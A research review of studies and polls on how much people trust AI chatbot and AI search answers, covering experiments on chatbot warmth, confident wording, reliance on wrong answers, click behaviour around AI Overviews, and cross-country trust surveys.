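Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google. Of the 173 people in the analysis, 113 used both every day, while 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5:

| Statement (shortened) | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google alone |
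|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I'd prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, despite some errors | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| I'd prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite some errors | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| I'd prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite some errors | 3.48 | 2.68 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in trust in Google. When they had to choose, 58% of people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily trusted ChatGPT more, while 83% of the Google group trusted Google more. People who trusted ChatGPT more tended to see it as more human-like. Among daily users of both tools, 70% rated ChatGPT high on both trust and human-likeness. The Google group was split, with 33% rating ChatGPT high on both and 38% rating it low on both.

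Yazan and colleagues interpret the last three rows as willingness to trade accuracy for ease or a more personal experience, but the statements are not a good test of this. People in the Google group might disagree because they care about accuracy, or because they don't prefer ChatGPT. The survey also didn't directly measure how often people thought each tool was wrong. Someone who believes ChatGPT makes fewer mistakes than the pages Google finds can agree with all three statements without giving up any accuracy.

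Both groups most often chose personalized responses as a reason to prefer ChatGPT. The next most common reason was clearer answers for daily users of both tools, and speed on certain queries for the Google group. The Google group most liked the absence of ads in ChatGPT's design.

There were no significant differences between men and women. According to the abstract, middle-aged adults use ChatGPT less but trust it more, but the averages only partly support this. Average trust in ChatGPT was 3.81 among people aged 18 to 30, 4.26 at 30 to 40, 3.79 at 40 to 55 and 4.15 above 55, so the 40-to-55 group trusted it least. Each age group had only 32 to 51 people, so this uneven pattern could easily be chance. Use showed a clearer pattern, falling steadily with age. People over 55 were also the least willing to accept errors in return for ease, human-likeness or conversation.

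The survey can't show whether trust leads to daily use or results from it. People who trust ChatGPT have a reason to use it every day, but daily use may also build trust if most answers seem fine. People who catch it making things up may stop using it daily, which would leave the more trusting users in the daily group. Enthusiasm for new technology could increase both trust and use. The same problem affects human-likeness, because people may see a tool as more human-like when they already trust it. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the direction is an open question.

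### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and recorded what people did. They gave 199 people, with an average age of 46, six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot used GPT-4.1 and linked to its sources. Each person saw three correct answers and three wrong ones, assigned to questions at random.

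The researchers chose questions on which sources were easy to confuse. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study.

Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. It added "Amazing question!", emojis, emotional words and an offer to explore the topic together. Participants rated its warmth at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral version's at 4.78. Even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm, which may have limited the effect.

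Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened Google's web results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited. The researchers separately counted messages to the chatbot, visits to other AI sources (including AI summaries) and visits to ordinary pages. A visit counted as checking even if the person didn't read the page. Recording visits is still better than asking people to remember what they checked. However, most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

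When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (p = .030). For someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's wrong answer, warmth would raise that chance to about 67%. This estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 52% to 80%. Warmth had no detectable effect on any kind of checking or on accuracy.

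More agreement with wrong answers need not mean lower accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so some people may have switched from one wrong answer to another. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable drop in accuracy.

Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on agreement when the chatbot was wrong (0.72 on the model's log-odds scale) as when it was right (0.66). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect for wrong answers, but the effect for right answers only just missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may make people more likely to agree whatever the answer, though this is uncertain because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = .077).

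Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them disliked the warmth. The researchers conclude that warmth affected participants subconsciously. That is possible, but participants may also have rarely mentioned warmth because it hardly affected them.

### Who checked, and who agreed

Differences between people were much larger. For ordinary web pages, 82 participants checked on all six questions and 63 on none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

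People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages. They also did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they followed it either way. People who thought a question was hard for a chatbot rejected its answers more often, including the correct ones. People more familiar with AI terms were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but they didn't check more.

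The researchers treat trust as an attitude participants brought to the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who checked every answer and found three mistakes would have good reason to report low trust. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, and low trust may also have led people to check.

Participants who consulted other AI sources more often answered more questions correctly, and the researchers suggest using one AI tool to verify another. But individual participants did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. The advantage may therefore come from differences between the people who use several AI tools and those who don't, rather than from the extra checking. Visiting ordinary web pages made no detectable difference to accuracy.

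### Friendly is not the same as trusted

The same researchers found no detectable effect of warmth on trust in a larger experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They had 407 people in Britain consider a budget that experts recommended for a fictional city's flood barriers. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. Some people got a warm version of the assistant, and some got explanations tailored to their job or hobbies. Tailoring had no detectable effect on trust either, and neither feature detectably changed decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

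The neutral, untailored assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth without tailoring made the assistant less persuasive, but the warm, tailored version was about as persuasive as the neutral one. There was no correct budget, so the experiment can't show whether warmth leads people to make mistakes.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that community health workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones overall. With a chatbot that spoke like a health department, the figures were 90.5% and 9.1%. One worker said that when the friendly version confirmed something, "I didn't stop to think". The 9.1% figure may rest on very few cases, since one answer in eleven would produce it. The chatbots differed in authority as well as friendliness.

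### Seeming human and seeming competent

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied warmth and competence separately. The researchers instructed a chatbot to show a low, medium or high level of each, and 58 people, mostly students, tried every combination. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.60. Warmth raised human-likeness by 1.31 points, but competence had no significant effect on it.

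Competence therefore raised trust without making the chatbot seem more human. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because most of the gain came between low and medium competence, and a chatbot instructed to be incompetent may be worse than any real product. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) reports a similar separation among older adults, for whom an agreeable personality mainly made an assistant seem more empathetic, while the information it cited affected how intelligent it seemed.

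The largest test of human-like design found no overall effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with one of four versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, a warm, informal style and varying reply speeds. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the least human-like version. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives. The averages were practically identical, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference.

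Ratings of the chatbot's competence didn't change either, which may be why trust stayed the same. The effect on trust may vary by country. Human-like design seemed to raise reported trust in Brazil, and one version lowered it in Japan, but these results are tentative because only about 100 people tried each version in each country. The researchers did this work at Google, which makes chatbots. The conversations covered everyday topics such as food, so the result might differ for medical advice.

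Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions by text with either an AI model or another participant. The AI advisers persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. If seeming human were the main source of trust, the human advisers should have done better. The AI models were probably more fluent and better informed, which again points to apparent competence.

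### Does the back-and-forth matter?

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared conversation with an assistant to a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without reasons. On the final question, which the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, the assistant always supported the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of students in conversation and 17% with the hint.

This doesn't show that turn-taking persuades people, because the conversation also contained arguments. A fairer comparison would give the second group the same arguments on a static page. In an earlier experiment in the series, longer conversations were if anything slightly less persuasive. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports similar changes of opinion after static messages and live dialogue. But people became more confident in their views after live conversations, and not after reading the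 static AI message. Dialogue may make people surer of a view without making them more likely to adopt it.

### Sounding sure

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of an answer's wording unusually well. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They never saw the answer itself, so its content could not affect their choice.

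People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers and 15% of its Japanese ones. If people relied on wrong answers as readily as right ones, they would rely on a wrong answer in about 7% of such cases in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two tests used different questions.

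Hedging made people more cautious, though less so in Japanese, where phrases like "I think" are more routine. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements, with no expression of confidence, than on emphatic ones.

### Clearer prose, faster answers or habit

Clear writing may explain some of the trust that researchers attribute to human-likeness. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on health information, some participants praised AI answers for being easy to understand, while others preferred the human touch. After getting the task wrong, one participant in Mayerhofer and colleagues' study described the AI's answers as concise and "much more reliable".

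*Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes a test with no chatbot personality involved. People read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after the texts had been passed from one AI to another about a hundred times. They rated the AI versions 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. The AI had also made cautious language more assertive, so the effects of polish and certainty are hard to separate. Clarity alone does not always increase trust, since readers in the 2023 survey of encyclopedia texts found ChatGPT's writing clearer than Wikipedia's but no more trustworthy.

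The evidence that speed increases trust is weaker. In the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and Google, the ChatGPT group was faster but reported almost the same trust as the Google group. Speed is also hard to separate from human-likeness, since 22.5% of participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study mentioned response speed when explaining why a chatbot did or didn't seem human.

Habit fits the survey results better. In both 2026 experiments by Yazan and colleagues, frequent chatbot users reported more trust, and in the flood-barrier experiment they were rating an assistant they had never used. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant link between past AI use and how human the chatbot seemed, so regular users may trust chatbots more without finding them more human. But people may use chatbots often because they already trust them, and more use did not increase trust in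 the August 2026 experiment with AI Mode.

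## When people act on an answer and when they check it

People's stated trust in an AI answer is a poor predictor of what they do with it. When AI systems give wrong answers in experiments, people often act on them, and in one case everyone who got a wrong answer did. When the system is right, people usually do at least as well as those using traditional search, and in much less time.

### Trust ratings, time and clicks

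Li and Aral write that trust "predicts behavior", but the links they found in the AI groups are weak. Each extra point on the seven-point credibility scale went with 1.1 seconds less on the page and 0.1 more clicks. Both links are statistically significant, but with 36,765 ratings even a tiny link would be. Credibility ratings explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time and in clicks. On average, people who gave an answer the top rating spent about 7 seconds less on it than people who gave it the bottom rating, while individual times typically differed from the predicted time by about a minute.

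Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those needed to answer the six rating questions, so the extra clicks don't mean that people opened more sources. The average was more than eight clicks, and only about one in five of these participants had any source links to open.

In Li and Aral's study, highlighting lowered credibility and participants who saw it spent 5.1 seconds less per page, while links raised credibility and participants who had them spent longer. These differences between groups are the opposite of what we would expect if people who trust AI more evaluate its answers less critically, as Li and Aral suggest they may. Time on the page probably depends more on what there is to read and click than on trust.

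These participants also had no decision to make, so neither measure captures reliance. The experiment on chatbot warmth came closer by recording visits to outside pages, but it couldn't show whether low trust led people to check answers or checking lowered their trust.

### Choosing a car with an unreliable assistant

Reliance is easier to see in tasks with a right answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Participants used either a search engine built on Bing or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, assigned at random. The AI tool answered in sentences but couldn't hold a conversation.

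| | AI search | Traditional search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 4.41 | 3.10 |
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct choices, fifth task | 47% | 93% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one on the easy tasks. The AI group asked fewer but more detailed questions, often naming both vehicles and asking for the ratio directly.

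The fifth task was designed to draw a wrong answer from the AI tool. Everyone compared the same two vehicles, one of them the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Of the 51 people in the AI group, 27 got a wrong answer from the tool, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got a right answer and all chose correctly.

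Whether people got a right answer depended largely on how they asked. Among those who sent one query, most of the people who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate answers. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the first version of the paper, notes that nobody questioned a wrong figure, even though it was oddly small for a large SUV.

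Afterwards, both groups rated their results as highly reliable, and about equally so (p = 0.91), even though more than half of the AI group had just acted on a wrong answer.

The researchers chose the fifth task because the tool tended to fail on it, so the result shows how people respond to an error, not how often they encounter one. Participants also had little reason to check answers, because checking took time and they earned a flat $4 with no bonus for correct choices. Someone spending their own money on a car would presumably look further. The AI tool gave no sources, and it always gave the same response to the same query, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake.

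### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people compare three pairs of SUVs using an AI search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw each measurement in green if the model had given that number a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks. The third task was again likely to produce an error.

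On that task, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people with coloured text whose first query covered the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. With plain text, 2 of 19 followed up on either task.

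The colours roughly doubled the share of correct choices but hardly changed how reliable people said the tool was. Average reliability ratings were 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone, and neither coloured version differed significantly from plain text. Someone who looked only at these ratings might miss the improvement in choices. Li and Aral's highlighting did lower ratings, but they didn't test whether it improved decisions.

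The setup favoured the marks, however. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so the red marks usually appeared where there was an error, and a follow-up question usually fixed it. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw the marks chose the wrong vehicle. In ordinary use, a model can give a high probability to a wrong number, which would then appear in reassuring green.

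### Fact-checking with ChatGPT or Wikipedia

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested reliance on a wider range of errors. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half true and half false, from a collection that people had written to fool others. There were five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims, the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and the third saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same passages. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and the fifth saw arguments by ChatGPT, first that the claim was true and then that it was false.

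ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of claims. The table shows how often participants were correct, depending on whether that verdict was right:

| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

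Overall, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%. People took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The chatbot group in the 2023 comparison with Google had a similar problem with fact-checking.

Participants sided with ChatGPT on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong. People who saw only the claims gave the same answer as ChatGPT 61% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. Nearly half of the 22-point gap may therefore reflect the claims themselves rather than any skill at spotting bad explanations. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

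People would have scored about 78% if they had accepted everything ChatGPT wrote, compared with the 74% they achieved. Per 100 claims, they correctly overruled ChatGPT about 8 times and wrongly overruled it about 10 times. Telling them to be more sceptical would not necessarily have helped, because they needed to know which explanations to doubt.

ChatGPT's accuracy also determines which kind of help is better on average. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations would be better than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Newer models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5, so explanations are more likely to be the better choice, unless the newer models' remaining errors are harder to notice.

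The group that saw both the explanation and the passages most closely resembles people who see an AI summary above a list of links. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read some of the passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong they were correct only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding an explanation helped people who already had the passages. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but led to more mistakes when the single explanation would have been right.

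### Fewer outside sites and better choices

Relying on a chatbot without looking elsewhere can also work well. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes an experiment by Carolin Kaiser and colleagues in which 1,503 Americans chose the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. Each person started with either ChatGPT or Google and could visit any other site.

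Among ChatGPT users, 12% visited an outside site, compared with 73% of Google users. The ChatGPT users were faster and chose correctly more often. When the task was to pick a theme park, and the relevant information was harder to find, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users.

Google users mostly have to open a page to get an answer, so the 73% doesn't measure how often they check one. ChatGPT users who open a page already have an answer and are more likely to be checking it. The gap in visits therefore exaggerates the difference in caution. Still, 41% of ChatGPT users chose the wrong park and few consulted another site, so many must have chosen wrongly without doing so.

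Despite their better results, participants still preferred Google for future searches, partly out of habit and partly because they trusted it. People's choice of tool may change slowly too. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues of people who had started using chatbots at least weekly. They used search engines as much as before for about five months. Their searches then fell to 21.7% below the earlier average, a decline that would not show up in an hour-long experiment.

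Being able to check other sources does not guarantee accurate answers either. Yazan and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with an AI system and could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

### When the more accurate tool leaves more errors

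The number of errors users miss depends on how accurate a tool is and how often they check its answers. Suppose one tool is right 95% of the time and its users check 10% of its answers, while another is right 90% of the time and its users check 60%. Assume for now that people check right and wrong answers equally often and that a check always exposes an error. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic for people to check a more accurate tool less often.

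| Per 1,000 answers | More accurate tool | Less accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 100 |
| Answers checked | 100 | 600 |
| Errors caught | 5 | 60 |
| Errors left | 45 | 40 |

The more accurate tool makes half as many errors but leaves its users with more of them. In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *v* the share of wrong answers that users check, and *d* the chance that a check exposes the error, the share of errors left is

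*e* × (1 − *v* × *d*).

If checking an answer always exposes any error in it, users of the less accurate tool are left with fewer errors only if they check more than 55% of its answers. The result also depends on how reliable the checks are. If a check exposes 70% of errors, the more accurate tool leaves 46.5 errors per 1,000 answers and the other leaves 58. In this example, a check has to expose more than about 91% of errors for the less accurate tool to leave fewer. A quick check against a second AI system that tends to miss the same errors probably wouldn't expose that many.

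Users of the less accurate tool make 500 extra checks to avoid five errors. Making 100 checks per error avoided is worthwhile for drug doses but not for trivia. It would be much better to shift checks from right answers to wrong ones. If users of the more accurate tool still made only 100 checks but covered half of its wrong answers, they would be left with 25 errors. But in the warmth experiment, people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, so they would need some signal of which answers to check.

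### Clicks when an AI summary appears

Outside experiments with set tasks, researchers can rarely tell whether a search ended in a mistake, but they can count clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, which included 68,879 distinct Google queries. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. The researchers' employer, the Pew Research Center, reported that 58% of the panel had at least one such search that month.

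People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% without. Both differences remained when the researchers allowed for query length and form and for differences between people.

These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. They also recorded only the first three cited sources, so the 1% figure could be slightly too low. They compared different searches, so they couldn't establish that the Overviews caused the drop in clicks.

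Agarwal and Sen's field experiment gives better evidence of cause because it removed Overviews at random. Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5% (Agarwal, 2026). Clicks on adverts and the total number of searches didn't change.

The clicks lost to Google's AI Overviews don't seem to have been mainly hasty ones. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports that people stayed on websites about as long, and returned to the search page about as often, with Overviews as without. If Overviews had removed only hasty clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer, with fewer returns to the search page.

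People may open more sources when they know researchers are studying their searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a usability study in which links inside the Overview had click rates of 7.4% on desktop and 19% on phones. These rates are well above Pew's 1%, though the two studies also differed in their tasks and may have counted clicks differently. Many participants in the usability study treated the Overview as a complete answer.

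### What a missing click can mean

People who close the page after reading an AI summary leave the same record whatever their reason. Three people could search for how often adults need a tetanus booster, read "every 10 years" in the summary, and close the page. The first believes it and books an appointment. The second already knew the schedule and wanted a reminder. The third was curious after a conversation and doesn't care much whether the answer is right. Only the first has relied on the answer in a way that could do harm. A fourth person might close the page because they didn't find it helpful.

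Search companies have long recognised that people sometimes leave without clicking because the results page has already given them what they needed. They call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that increased clicks but lowered the predicted rate of good abandonment. Another ranking change reduced clicks but raised the predicted rate, and longer-term use of the search engine gave no sign that people were worse off. The predictions came from a model, not from asking users, so they don't establish which change people preferred, but they show why a company might not want to maximise clicks.

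In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) uses Agarwal and Sen's results to argue that AI Overviews take traffic from publishers without benefiting users. The loss of traffic is clear, but the unchanged ratings are weaker evidence that users didn't benefit, because they may have saved too few clicks to notice. People didn't search more, as they probably would have if the summaries had often left them without an answer. But people who accepted a wrong summary would also have had no reason to search again.

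Clicks are also a poor measure of distrust. A person may open a link to buy something, to read more about an answer they believe, or to check the answer. Someone checking an answer may also use the ordinary results below the summary, so the 1% of visits with a click on a cited source does not capture all checking. Still, because clicks on cited sources are so rare, few people would notice a bad link.

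Researchers could separate these motives by briefly questioning a random sample of people as they leave a results page. They would ask what answer each person took away, how sure they were of it, and whether they planned to act on it. They would then check the answer for accuracy, and could message each person a week later to ask what they had done. This would link trust, accuracy and reliance for the same search, which neither browsing records nor questionnaires can do alone.

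## What population surveys find, and which users trust AI answers more

Three-quarters of people who use AI to answer factual questions trust the answers, according to a survey of nine countries in August and September 2026. In other recent polls, trust in AI answers or tools ranged from 6% to 53%. Much of this spread comes from differences in whom the pollsters asked and what they asked about. People who use AI trust it far more than people who don't, but the polls can't show whether using it made them more trusting.

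### The main polls side by side

The newest figures come from the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The report covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. According to a summary in fg-zettelkasten (2026), an online collection of research notes, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country. Simon (2026), one of the report's authors, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that few users expressed distrust, and that many people have no clear or strong view of whether AI output is trustworthy.

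The same team ran a six-country survey a year earlier. Their *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) gives separate results for AI answers in search engines and for named products such as ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, covers trust in news from chatbots in many more countries. Press Gazette reports the British figure from that survey.

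Two other polls asked US adults about search. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* surveyed 5,153 adults. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) surveyed 2,000 and describes trust as "the defining challenge" for AI search. *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) compares the US with the 18 other markets YouGov surveyed.

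| Source and date | Who answered | What they rated | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, Aug–Sept 2026 | People in nine countries who used AI for factual questions | The answers | 75% |
| Simon, Aug–Sept 2026 | People in nine countries who used AI for news | The answers | 72% |
| Jarboe, published July 2026 | Americans who search online | Information from AI assistants | 28% (search engines: 70%) |
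| Reuters Institute, published June 2026 | Everyone, worldwide | News from AI chatbots | 20% |
| Reuters Institute, published June 2026 | Chatbot users, worldwide | News from AI chatbots | 44% |
| Press Gazette, same survey | Everyone in the UK | News from AI chatbots | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, Aug 2025 | Americans who had seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 53% (6% "a lot") |
| Simon and colleagues, June–July 2025 | People in six countries who had seen AI search answers | The search answers | 50% |
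| Simon and colleagues, June–July 2025 | Everyone in six countries | ChatGPT | 29% |

The quality of the samples varies. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and interviews some people by telephone. Simon and colleagues used online panels that people choose to join, and they warn that these include too many well-educated people and miss people who are offline. They treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless. These sampling problems could shift a result by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 20% and 75%.

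### Users and everyone else

The 20% and the 44% in the table come from the same survey and the same question. Only 17% of non-users trusted news from chatbots, and non-users made up most of the sample. If *u* is the share of users, the overall figure has to satisfy

0.44*u* + 0.17(1 − *u*) = 0.20,

which gives *u* ≈ 0.11. Allowing for rounding, *u* could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. That matches the 10% of respondents who used chatbots for news in a given week and is far below the share who use them for anything at all. The 44% therefore almost certainly describes people who get news from chatbots. The 20% mostly describes people who have never tried it or rarely do.

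The British figure of 6% is 14 points below the worldwide average, and low use accounts for only two of those points. Just 4% of people in the UK used chatbots for news, but if British users and non-users were as trusting as their counterparts worldwide, overall trust in the UK would still be about 18%. The rest of the gap reflects more sceptical attitudes among British people.

The rate of trust in AI search answers also differs between all respondents and those who have seen such answers. In the 2025 six-country survey, 54% of respondents had seen one in the past week, and half of those trusted them. That is 27% of all respondents, close to the 29% who trusted ChatGPT.

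YouGov's gap between AI assistants and search engines is harder to explain this way, because both figures describe Americans who search online. But these people are less familiar with AI assistants than with search engines. In YouGov's British results, described in Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*, 85% of online searchers had used a search engine in the past 30 days and almost a third had used an AI assistant.

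If a third of American searchers also use AI assistants, and only 17% of non-users trust them, as in the Digital News Report, then about half of users would have to trust them for the overall figure to reach 28%. Trust among users would still be 20 points lower for AI assistants than for search engines, but that is half the overall gap. The smaller gap would also fit better with Mendel and colleagues' survey of Americans who had used both tools for health questions, which found no significant difference in trust between the two.

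### The product, the subject and the word "trust"

Polls that name a product partly measure its fame. Simon and colleagues asked people "how much do you trust or distrust the following generative AI chatbots or tools". Respondents could answer that they had never heard of a product, and those who did so still counted in the published percentages. Leaving them out changes the ranking:

| Product | Trusted by, all respondents | Had heard of it | Trusted by, those who had heard of it |
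|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 73% | 40% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 50% | 36% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 32% | 38% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 46% | 26% |

Among people who recognise the names, ChatGPT's lead over Copilot falls from 17 points to about two, and Meta AI, which ties with Copilot among all respondents, is well behind it. Some people who recognise a name have never used the product, so even the last column partly reflects opinions not based on experience.

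Trust also depends on what people are asked about, as three British results show. In 2025, 20% of people in the UK trusted ChatGPT. In the 2026 Digital News Report, 6% trusted news from AI chatbots. But Dataconomy cites BBC research in which more than a third of UK adults, including nearly half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarise the news accurately. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between surveys. Summarising an article is a limited task, and people may well believe AI can do it while objecting to chatbots as a source of news. Trust in news is also low in general, with only 37% of people worldwide trusting most news most of the time.

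Even among people who get news from AI, 72% trusted the answers in the nine-country survey, compared with 44% in the Digital News Report. A plausible reason is that people who rate the answers they received are thinking of their own questions, while people who rate "news from AI chatbots" may be thinking of everything they have heard about chatbots and news. The mix of countries is an unlikely explanation, because the Digital News Report includes many places in Asia, Africa and Latin America where chatbot use is growing fastest, and trust tends to be higher where use is higher.

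Pew's 53% and the six-country survey's 50% are not equivalent, because Simon and colleagues gave people a neutral option. A sizeable minority chose it, and 20% said they did not trust the answers. Almost all of Pew's American respondents reported either at least some trust (53%) or little or none (46%). Most of the 53% had only "some" trust, and such people could easily have chosen a neutral option. Only 6% of Pew's respondents trusted AI summaries "a lot".

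Some people also give reasons for trusting AI that have little to do with accuracy. In the six-country survey, people who trusted AI search answers mentioned their speed and convenience, and the vast amount of information AI draws together. In the 2026 survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. So most people who use AI and trust its answers don't seem to have chosen it because they trust it more than the alternatives.

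Among Pew respondents who had seen AI summaries, 72% found them at least somewhat useful, but only 53% had at least some trust in them. So at least 19% found the summaries useful without trusting them much.

### Age, income and education

Young people use AI far more than older people, but the difference in trust is smaller. In the 2025 six-country survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. Among people who had seen AI search answers, younger adults were only slightly more likely to trust them. The difference in trust is probably smaller partly because this comparison leaves out people who hadn't seen the answers, including many older people who avoid AI or don't notice it.

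In the United States, younger adults are also more likely to read AI search summaries and to find them useful. In February 2026, 72% of adults under 30 said they read the summaries, compared with 60% of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). In the 2025 survey, a quarter of under-30s found the information extremely or very useful, compared with 12% of people aged 65 and over.

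Yet *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young Americans are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Somebody can trust an AI summary of a film's plot and still worry about finding a job. Similarly, women in the six-country survey were less likely than men to expect AI to improve their lives, but about as likely to trust AI answers in search. Polls about AI's effects on society are therefore a poor guide to who trusts its answers.

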